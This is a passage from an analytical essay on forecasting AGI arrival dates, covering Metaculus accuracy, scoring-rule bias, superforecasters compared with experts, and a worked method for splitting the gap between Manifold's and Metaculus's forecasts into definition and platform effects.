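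Another critic calculated that the community's Brier score on AI questions was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Metaculus replied that the calculation used only some of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because some questions have close to even odds.

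The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by treating each distribution as a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible cutoff, and averaging their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the whole range.

The reply shows that the forecasts contain information, but the baselines are easy to beat. In a partly different set of AI questions, about 37% had resolved YES. Someone who knew that and entered 37% on every question would have scored about 0.23, so the community's advantage over that constant forecast is small.

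The reply also doesn't settle whether people forecast carelessly. The 64 questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, or about five each. That average doesn't suggest mass-produced guesses, but it could hide a few people who forecast on everything. A crowd can also be right about next year's AI benchmarks after two minutes' thought and still need much longer to say anything useful about AGI. Metaculus itself says that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

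#### A scoring rule that favours early dates

Incentives can also push a forecast in one direction. The Good Judgment Project averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open, then averaged over questions. As technicalities and colleagues point out, this rewards exaggeration on questions that can resolve early, such as "Will it happen before 2030?"

Suppose a question runs for two months. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first month, which would close the question, and no chance after that. A forecaster enters *x* for the first month and 0 for the second. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *x*)². If it doesn't, the perfect second month halves the penalty for the first, and the score is *x*²/2. The expected score is

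0.2(1 − *x*)² + 0.8(*x*²/2),

and its lowest value is at *x* = 1/3. The forecaster believes 20% but does best by entering 33%.

A platform that scored AGI questions this way would show higher probabilities than a market whose users held the same beliefs. A site can avoid this bias by, for example, scoring the question until its original deadline, even if the event happens earlier. It helps to check which rule a poll used before comparing it with a market.

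### Superforecasters, experts and Metaculus

Much of the 30% advantage that superforecasters are often said to have over professional intelligence analysts, including by Penn Today, comes from aggregation. An analysis by technicalities and colleagues found that the analysts' market had competed against the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts, applied to a pool of forecasters who were mostly not superforecasters. When ordinary forecasters and analysts both used markets, they did about equally well.

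Evidence that skilled forecasters outperform experts is also more limited than commonly assumed. The same review found only one study comparing a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts. That study was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The review suggests that expertise may matter more in a technical field such as machine learning.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most useful comparison for AGI dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. Hadshar and the institute reported that one question asked when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve the APPS programming problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. These criteria are close to those in Metaculus's general AI question, except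 that the Atari game replaces the model car task.

| Forecast on 31 October 2022 | Number of people | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 |
| Tournament, experts | 23–24 | 2046 |
| Metaculus, general AI | – | 2040 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | – | 2028 |

Learning an old video game is surely easier than building a model car with a robot, but a two-hour Turing test is harder than the one in the weakly general question. Metaculus forecasters would therefore probably have dated the tournament's system between 2028 and 2040. If so, the superforecasters' date for the same event was 20 to 32 years later than Metaculus's, and the experts' date was 6 to 18 years later.

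This gap reflects more than a difference between people. Tournament participants discussed the question in teams and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. They also knew what Metaculus was forecasting. One team's written summary mentions the site's AGI date and suggests giving it some weight because of the community's track record. The median superforecaster still gave a date decades later than Metaculus's.

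The 14-year gap between the tournament's two groups is easier to interpret. The wording, day and system were the same, so the gap comes from who the participants were, including what they knew. This is the best available measurement of how much participants can affect an AGI date. But the groups were small, and fewer than half of the superforecasters answered this question. Nine of the experts specialised in AI, and their median was also 2046.

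Both groups gave later dates when the tournament defined the arrival of AGI as the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which puts their median around 2077 by linear interpolation. The same method gives about 2056 for experts. The gap between the groups grows from 14 years to 21, so the effect of participants on the date depends on the definition they are forecasting.

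Forecasters with good track records disagreed too. In January 2023 Samotsvety, the forecasting group mentioned earlier, gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050, defining AGI by a demanding Turing test. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the three months since the tournament ended. That may have moved some people's dates, but it is hard to believe it explains the whole gap between 21% and 63%.

By 2026 the order had reversed on another question, with superforecasters giving an earlier date than experts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

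That assumption could hide a disagreement. If experts gave the milestone an 85% chance this century and superforecasters gave it 75%, for example, the experts' median of 2050 would mean a 42.5% unconditional chance by that year, and the superforecasters' median of 2047 would mean only 37.5%. Without the condition, the superforecasters' median might be later than the experts'.

The panel's dates are 17 to 20 years later than that July's Metaculus median for general AI. But the panel's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, while Metaculus's question requires passing four tests, so most of the gap could come from the difference in definition. Unlike the 2022 tournament's question, the panel's isn't close enough to Metaculus's to measure the effect of having different participants.

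### Bias, information and noise

Two crowds can give different dates for the same event because one leans towards early dates whatever the evidence, because one knows something the other doesn't, or because the members of one are guessing. Satopää and colleagues' bias–information–noise model is meant to separate these explanations. Bias is an error that runs in the same direction across many forecasts. Information is the part of a forecast that tracks what happens, and noise is variation unrelated to what happens.

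Estimating bias, information and noise takes many questions with known outcomes. Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen and a crowd's average forecast is 50%. The crowd is biased towards YES by 10 percentage points. If its forecasts averaged 70% for the events that happened and 37% for those that didn't, they also contained information. Any scatter that this information doesn't explain is noise. The actual model estimates all three together from the same quantities.

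*Research Summary: Prediction Polling*, a forum post about this literature, reports the results of applying the model to the Good Judgment data. Training, teamwork and selecting superforecasters all improved accuracy. About half of each improvement came from less noise, a quarter from less bias and a quarter from more information. This split is best treated as approximate, because the post's writer couldn't follow all of the mathematics and suspected that the three quantities don't quite correspond to their names.

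If the superforecasters' advantage is mostly lower noise, it is little evidence of whether their AGI date should be earlier or later than everyone else's. Individual noise partly cancels out in a crowd's median. Noise could still account for part of a 14-year gap between two medians, since each group had only a few dozen people, but a gap that persisted in larger groups would have to come mainly from differences in bias or information.

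Nobody can run the model on AGI dates because AGI hasn't arrived. Without an outcome, if one crowd forecasts 2030 and another forecasts 2060, either could be the biased one. Disagreement within a crowd is also ambiguous, because a forecast doesn't show what information it is based on. Two people may both forecast 2028, one after working at an AI company and the other after reading a headline.

The arrival of AGI wouldn't solve this either. It would resolve many questions at once, but they would count for little more than one outcome because they all depend on the same event. Resolved questions about nearer AI milestones are more useful. Metaculus had 152 of them when it replied to its critics, enough to begin estimating the bias in its crowd's AI forecasts over months or a few years.

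### From three months to ten years

The Good Judgment questions in *Crowd Prediction Systems* stayed open for a median of 82 days. In June 2026, a question about whether AGI would arrive before 2030 had three and a half years left, almost 16 times as long.

The short-run results can't be extrapolated to 42 months. In the experiment where traders also stated their beliefs, prices started 0.042 ahead of polls in the best conditions and lost 0.014 relative to them with each extra month. At that rate, prices would be 0.55 behind after 42 months. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.5 on that scale, so prices would have to be much less accurate than that. The advantage of polls must level off at some point, but nobody has measured where.

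Medians and means are calculated the same way whether a question lasts a week or a century, but the best settings for an aggregation formula may differ. Extremising, which pushes the average forecast further from 50%, works partly because each forecaster knows something the others don't, so a simple average understates what they know together. People who forecast AGI mostly read the same announcements and discuss the same charts, so extremising their average may just make it overconfident. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts is also riskier when those forecasts are reactions to last week's model release.

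Differences in skill are the hardest to carry over to AGI forecasts. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict events a few months away, usually in politics, where history provides many similar cases. That is some reason to listen to them about AGI, but there is hardly any record to show whether the same people are still the best at forecasting many years ahead. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved yes/no questions with forecasts made at least five years before they resolved.

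One way to score forecasts without waiting for a question to resolve is to pay people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* describes an experiment in which this "reciprocal scoring" produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did, on questions that did resolve. In a second experiment, on the effects of COVID-19 policies, 7 of the 19 people who answered a follow-up survey admitted that they hadn't always reported their exact beliefs. Some had entered what they thought the other group would say, even where they considered it wrong. On an AGI question, this could move everyone's forecasts towards the most familiar date, and their agreement would look like evidence for that date.

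## Computing the split, with a worked case

To split the gap between two platforms' forecasts into a definition effect and a platform effect, a reader needs at least a third forecast. It should come from a bridge question, which is on the same platform as one of the two forecasts and has the same resolution criteria as the other. Subtraction then gives the size of each effect, but the result can depend on which bridge question the reader uses. For Manifold's AGI clock and Metaculus's general AI question, even the sign of the platform effect depends on that choice.

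### Two routes across one gap

Suppose platform A forecasts AGI under definition *a*, and platform B forecasts it under a stricter definition *b*. The table gives four invented probabilities, one from each platform for each definition being met before 2030. Normally, each platform would publish only the forecast for its own definition.

| | Definition *a* | Definition *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 50% | 30% |
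| Platform B | 60% | 45% |

The published figures are 50% and 45%, a gap of 5 points. One way to get from one to the other is to change the definition first, while staying on platform A, and then change the platform:

(50 − 30) + (30 − 45) = 20 − 15 = 5.

The definition effect is then +20 points and the platform effect is −15. The other way is to change the platform first and then the definition:

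(50 − 60) + (60 − 45) = −10 + 15 = 5.

Now the definition effect is +15 and the platform effect is −10. Both calculations are correct. The easier definition adds 20 points to the forecasts of A's users and 15 points to those of B's users, so there is no single definition effect to find. The difference between the two, 5 points, is the interaction. (It equals the published gap here only by coincidence.)

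An interaction often means the two groups disagree about how hard the extra requirement is. If *b* can't happen without *a*, then A's users think *b* has a 60% chance of happening before 2030 if *a* does (30 ÷ 50), while B's users think it has a 75% chance (45 ÷ 60).

Averaging the two routes gives one number for each effect, +17.5 points for the definition and −12.5 for the platform, and these still add up to 5. This is the Shapley split, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed dividing the gains from cooperation by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Two causes have only two orders, but seven have 5,040 and would require 128 matching AGI forecasts, which nobody will collect.

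It is best to publish the results of both routes along with their average. The average is a fair summary if the routes give +20 and +15, but it describes neither platform if they give +31 and −4, as they do with the real figures below.

Percentages of the gap are a bad way to report the split. In the invented table, the definition accounts for 350% of the gap and the platform for −250%. A reader who saw only the 50% and 45% forecasts might conclude that the definition hardly matters, but it changes the forecast by at least 15 points on either platform. The Manifold commenter who saw the gap with Metaculus close at 2030 was looking at forecasts like these.

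### What to do about a missing forecast

The early-2025 comparison *Forecasting AGI* gives two of the four probabilities, which is enough to compute the gap but not to split it between definition and mechanism. A third probability completes one route. The other route, the interaction and the Shapley average all require the fourth.

You can often work out a range for a missing number, though. Suppose nobody has asked platform A about definition *b*. Because *b* is stricter, a consistent forecast for it must lie between 0% and 50%. The definition effect on A is therefore between 0 and +50 points, and the platform effect under *b* is between −45 and +5. Those ranges are wide, but they rule out A's users being much more optimistic than B's about *b*.

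Platform B's answers can narrow the range if we assume that both groups treat the extra requirement similarly. On B, the stricter definition lowers the forecast by 15 points, or a quarter. The same drop in points on A would give 35%, and the same proportional drop would give 37.5%. The actual figure in the table is 30%, so these estimates are 5 and 7.5 points too high. A sensible analyst would allow for such errors by letting the drop range from 5 to 25 points. The definition effect is then +5 to +25, and the platform effect is −20 to 0.

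The definition effect and the platform effect must add up to the gap of +5, so the ends of their ranges come in pairs. A definition effect of +25 goes with a platform effect of −20, and +5 goes with 0. Reporting +25 with 0 would imply a gap of +25.

The same is true of errors in reading the bridge. If the 30% should have been 33%, the definition effect falls by 3 points and the platform effect rises by 3. An error in a published figure changes the gap itself and whichever effect uses that figure.

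Suppose each of the four probabilities has a typical error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. Squared errors add up, so the results have these typical errors:

| Result | Typical error |
|---|---|
| An effect from one route | 2.8 points |
| A Shapley average | 2 points |
| The interaction | 4 points |

A definition effect of +17.5 is then far too large to be noise, but an interaction of 5 could easily be noise. The averages are more reliable because they use all four forecasts.

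Carry, the cost of tying up money, needs different treatment because it isn't random. Suppose platform B is an exchange that pays no interest, the deadline is three and a half years away, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A price of 45 cents could then reflect a belief anywhere from 37% to 52%, and a price of 60 cents a belief from 54% to 69%. If carry shifts both prices as far as it can in the same direction, the 15-point definition effect on B reflects a 17-point difference in belief. If it shifts them in opposite directions, the difference in belief could be anything from 2 to 32 points.

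Carry is part of the platform effect, so it shouldn't be subtracted from the −15 points on the first route. It does affect the estimate of how much of those 15 points reflects a difference of opinion, which in this example is between 7 and 22 points.

### Manifold's clock and Metaculus's general AI question

In spring 2025, Manifold's market *AGI When?* showed 2031, and Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was April 2030. Readers who compared the two would have thought Manifold's users expected AGI about a year later than Metaculus's users did.

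Metaculus's question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test is the natural link, since the clock's description proposes a Metaculus question of this kind as a standard. The test must last at least two hours, and the judges and human participants must all be experts on current AI and its failures. An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. This is more lenient than it sounds, because with five human participants, the AI could pass even if half the judges correctly identified it as the machine.

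| | High-quality Turing test | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Average 2031; 62% before 2030 | Average 2036, from 23 traders |
| Metaculus | Median 10 March 2029 (quartiles 12 August 2026 and September 2033) | Median 4 April 2030 (quartiles 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038) |

These readings all come from the first five months of 2025, but from different days. The general AI figure dates from 22 February, and the 62% was posted in April or May.

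#### Replacing the average with a median

The surviving copies of the clock don't include its yearly prices, but traders quoted some of them in the Manifold comments. One trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%. Another put 2025 at roughly 2% and 2049 at roughly 3%.

That leaves 60% for the four years from 2026 to 2029. If it was spread evenly, at 15% a year, the total reached 47% at the end of 2028 and 50% in mid-March 2029. The even spread is a guess, so it is worth trying others:

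| Probability on 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029 | Median |
|---|---|
| 21%, 17%, 12%, 10% | Early November 2028 |
| 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% | Mid-March 2029 |
| 9%, 13%, 17%, 21% | Early June 2029 |

More extreme shapes are possible, but traders would need an unusual reason to put most of the 60% on one year. A median between November 2028 and June 2029 is a reasonable estimate.

#### Splitting the gap in months

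The clock shows only a year, so the calculation below treats 2031 as mid-2031. A positive number means that a factor makes Manifold's date later than Metaculus's.

| Part of the gap | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Headline gap | +15 months | |
| Manifold shows an average rather than a median | +28 months | +25 to +32 |
| Turing test instead of general AI, on Metaculus | −13 months | |
| Manifold instead of Metaculus, for the Turing test | 0 months | −4 to +3 |

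Manifold's median was about a year earlier than Metaculus's, but averaging made its displayed forecast look more than a year later. The definition accounts for roughly all of the remaining 13-month gap, because the two sites' medians for a hard Turing test were only days apart.

This looks like a clean result: the criteria matter and the platform doesn't. It holds only at the median, however.

#### Splitting the same gap in probabilities

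The next table compares the chances by fixed dates. The Metaculus figures are linearly interpolated between its quartiles and median. Manifold's 2030 figure comes from the trader's sum, and its earlier figures assume the even spread.

| Before 1 January | Manifold, Turing test | Metaculus, Turing test | Metaculus, general AI | Platform effect | Definition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17% | 29% | 27% | −12 | +2 |
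| 2028 | 32% | 38% | 34% | −6 | +4 |
| 2029 | 47% | 48% | 41% | −1 | +7 |
| 2030 | 62% | 54% | 48% | +8 | +6 |

Manifold's traders put most of their probability on a few years around 2028, while Metaculus's forecasters spread theirs more widely. The two cumulative curves cross near the median, so comparing medians shows no difference between the platforms. For the probability of AGI by 2030, the platform effect is a little larger than the definition effect, and for the probability by 2027, the platform effect has the opposite sign. How much of the gap comes from the platform therefore depends on the date being compared.

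Several errors could change the 2030 row:

- The clock is noisy enough that the 62% could plausibly be off by as much as ten points, which puts the platform effect between −2 and +18.
- The general AI reading is about two months older than Manifold's. The probability of general AI before 2030 fell by roughly 2 points a month between February and October 2025. If it fell steadily, it was about 44% in late April, which makes the definition effect +10 and the whole gap 18 points. The platform effect stays at +8, because the general AI forecast doesn't enter into it.
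- The bridge doesn't match the clock exactly. The clock needs only a system *capable* of passing, while the Metaculus question needs someone to hold the test and publish the result. Consistent Metaculus forecasters would therefore give the clock's wording at least 54%. Apart from reading errors, +8 is the most the platform effect can be, and +6 is the least the definition effect can be.

The bridge may also be out of date. Metaculus had 174 forecasters on the Turing-test question when its median was 10 March 2029. By October 2025 it had 175, and the median had moved by two months, to 10 May 2029. Over roughly the same period, the general AI median moved by more than three years, to June 2033. Probably few people went back to the Turing-test question, though forecasters may instead have come to think that robotics was harder while their opinion of Turing tests stayed the same.

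If so, the definition effect grew from 13 months to 49 during 2025 mostly because forecasters didn't update their bridge forecasts. The 13 months may have the same problem, since nobody knows how recent the bridge's forecasts were in February. Up-to-date forecasts could have given the bridge an earlier or later date.

### A different bridge gives a different answer

Both platforms have questions on the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, the other standard proposed for the clock, so the bet allows a check that the long, informed test can't.

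The rules of the bet are demanding. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview the computer and three human participants for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. A full test has at least three trials. The Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, announces the winner, and no other Turing test counts.

On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% on 30 October 2025. Manifold's prices for the same bet were far lower:

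| Manifold market | Date of copy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Main market on the bet | April 2025 | 58% |
| Duplicate, with 63 traders | July 2025 | 60% |
| Main market | November 2025 | 52% |
| Another market, with the same title as Metaculus's question | November 2025 | 55% |
| Main market, with 985 traders | June 2026 | 54% |

The April price appears in the clock's description on Manifold. The November prices come from a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, and may be somewhat older than the copy. The last price comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing of one user's markets.

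The gap is 25 to 33 points, many times the few cents that separate busy matched contracts on real-money exchanges. No Manifold price in the table is close to 85%. Mismatched dates probably don't explain the gap, because Manifold's price stayed between 52% and 60% for more than a year. Metaculus's forecast doesn't seem to have moved much either, since it was about 88% when the clock market opened.

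So for one Turing test, Manifold's users are far more pessimistic than Metaculus's, and for another they are slightly more optimistic. Putting the two tests side by side fills all four cells with real forecasts:

| Before 2030 | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | High-quality or long, informed test |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, April–May 2025 | 58% | 62% |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 85% | 54% |

The second column treats the clock's wording and the long, informed test as the same event, although they differ slightly. Moving from that test to the bet lowers the forecast by 4 points on Manifold and raises it by 31 on Metaculus. Moving from Metaculus to Manifold lowers the forecast by 27 points for the bet and raises it by 8 for the long, informed test. The interaction is 35 points, larger than any of these effects. A Shapley average would put the definition effect at +13.5 points, which is far from the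 effect on either platform.

In the Manifold row, the clock has the higher probability, as it should, because it accepts any test of similar quality, including the one in the bet. The Metaculus row is harder to explain. The 85% may reflect the fact that the bet has an organiser, whereas nobody has promised to hold a test with expert judges and expert participants. Kapor could also concede. But Manifold's traders had discussed both points, and one trader thought Kurzweil should lose anyway.

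The difference could also come from who answered. In October 2025, Metaculus had 525 forecasters on the bet and 175 on the long, informed test. Some of the 525 may not have updated since Barnett's question opened in May 2020.

Using the bet as the bridge changes the split of the 14-point gap completely:

| Bridge on Metaculus | Forecast for the bridge | Platform effect | Definition effect | Total |
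|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial test | 54% | +8 | +6 | +14 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 85% | −23 | +37 | +14 |

The long, informed test is the better bridge because, like the clock, it can resolve on any suitable test, while the bet depends on one contest with one organiser. But a consistent forecaster should give the clock at least as high a probability as the bet. Metaculus forecasters who believe their 85% would therefore give the clock's wording 85% or more, so they can't also agree with Manifold about the clock. The platform effect would then be −23 or lower.

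The definition effect by 2030 is therefore probably positive, and could be anywhere from about 6 to 37 points. The platform effect could be +8 or −23 points, so the published figures aren't enough to determine its sign or its share of the gap.

### Manifold's own general AI market

The original comparison has a fourth forecast, from Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general AI question. We could use it to measure the definition effect on Manifold too, but the question would need active traders.

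The copy of the Metaculus question had an average of 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, a change of four months. During part of that year, the original question's median moved by more than three years. The copy's saved pages from both dates show 23 traders and a turnover of 12,000 mana, so its average mostly reflects what a few people thought before April 2025.

The average doesn't determine the probability of AGI before 2030 either. On a scale that runs to 2100, an average of 2036 is compatible with any value from 0% to 91%. The upper figure requires a forecast nobody believes, with 91% of the probability just before 2030 and the rest at 2100.

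Manifold's two averages are hard to compare directly, even though they come from the same site, because their date ranges end half a century apart. In April 2025, the average was 2031 for the Turing test and 2036 for general AI. By spring 2026, the Turing test average had moved to 2036 or 2038 while the general AI average had not moved, so the five-year gap had disappeared or slightly reversed. It is hard to see why general AI should come first, since it requires both a two-hour Turing test and a robot that can build a model car.

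### Can the 2026 gap be split?

By March 2026 the headline gap was larger, apparently three to five years. Manifold's clock showed 2036 or 2038, depending on the copy. Metaculus's general AI median was probably around early 2033, since it had been June 2033 in October 2025 and was February 2033 on 20 June 2026.

Nobody commenting in this period adds up the yearly prices, and an average of 2036 on the clock's scale is consistent with a median anywhere from 2026 to 2046. The difference between average and median could therefore explain none of the gap, explain all of it, or be several times larger than it.

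If an AI passes the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet by the end of 2029, a system capable of passing a high-quality Turing test must exist by then. Ignoring the chance that Kapor concedes too early, the clock's probability for the years before 2030 should therefore be at least the 54% that Manifold's market on the bet showed in June. That would put the clock's median in 2029 or earlier, more than three years before Metaculus's rather than after it.

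This would be a striking reversal, but it assumes traders keep the two markets consistent. With 54% of the probability before 2030, centred on 2028, the other 46% must average about 2045 to give an overall average of 2036. That is possible if most of the 46% is in the "2049 or later" bucket, where traders would put it if they doubted anyone would ever hold the test. For an overall average of 2038, the other 46% would have to average later than 2049, which the scale doesn't allow. So either the 2038 reading was a temporary distortion, or traders on the two markets disagreed. The available evidence doesn't show which site's median was earlier in March 2026.

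The bridge doesn't help either. The latest reading of the long, informed Turing test, from October 2025, is 10 May 2029. Subtracting that date from later general AI medians gives a definition effect of 45 months with the 20 June 2026 reading and 18 months with the 26 July reading, even though the definition did not change in those five weeks.

The missing information isn't hard to collect. Someone would have to record the yearly probabilities from Manifold's clock and save Metaculus's distributions for general AI and the long Turing test on the same day. That would give a proper median for Manifold and one complete route across the gap. Completing the other route would require more people to trade on Manifold's copy of the general AI question. Explaining the 30-point disagreement over the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would take more work, starting with checking how old the 525 Metaculus forecasts are.

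### Mistakes to check for

- Mixed dates. A bridge from October and a headline from July can create or remove two years of definition effect. If readings from one day don't exist, give the result for the earliest and latest plausible values.
- Matching by label. "Turing test" appears in both of Metaculus's bridge questions, and their forecasts differ by 31 points. Compare the judges, the pass mark and what happens if nobody holds a test.
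- An average subtracted from a median. In spring 2025 this mistake reversed the order of the two platforms.
- A neglected bridge. Check whether its forecast moves when news moves the larger questions. The number of people who have ever answered doesn't show this.
- A leftover called "mechanism". Whatever remains after the definition effect contains differences in participants, incentives and aggregation, but also old forecasts, small differences in wording and reading errors. Manifold's +8 points by 2030 could consist entirely of the last three.
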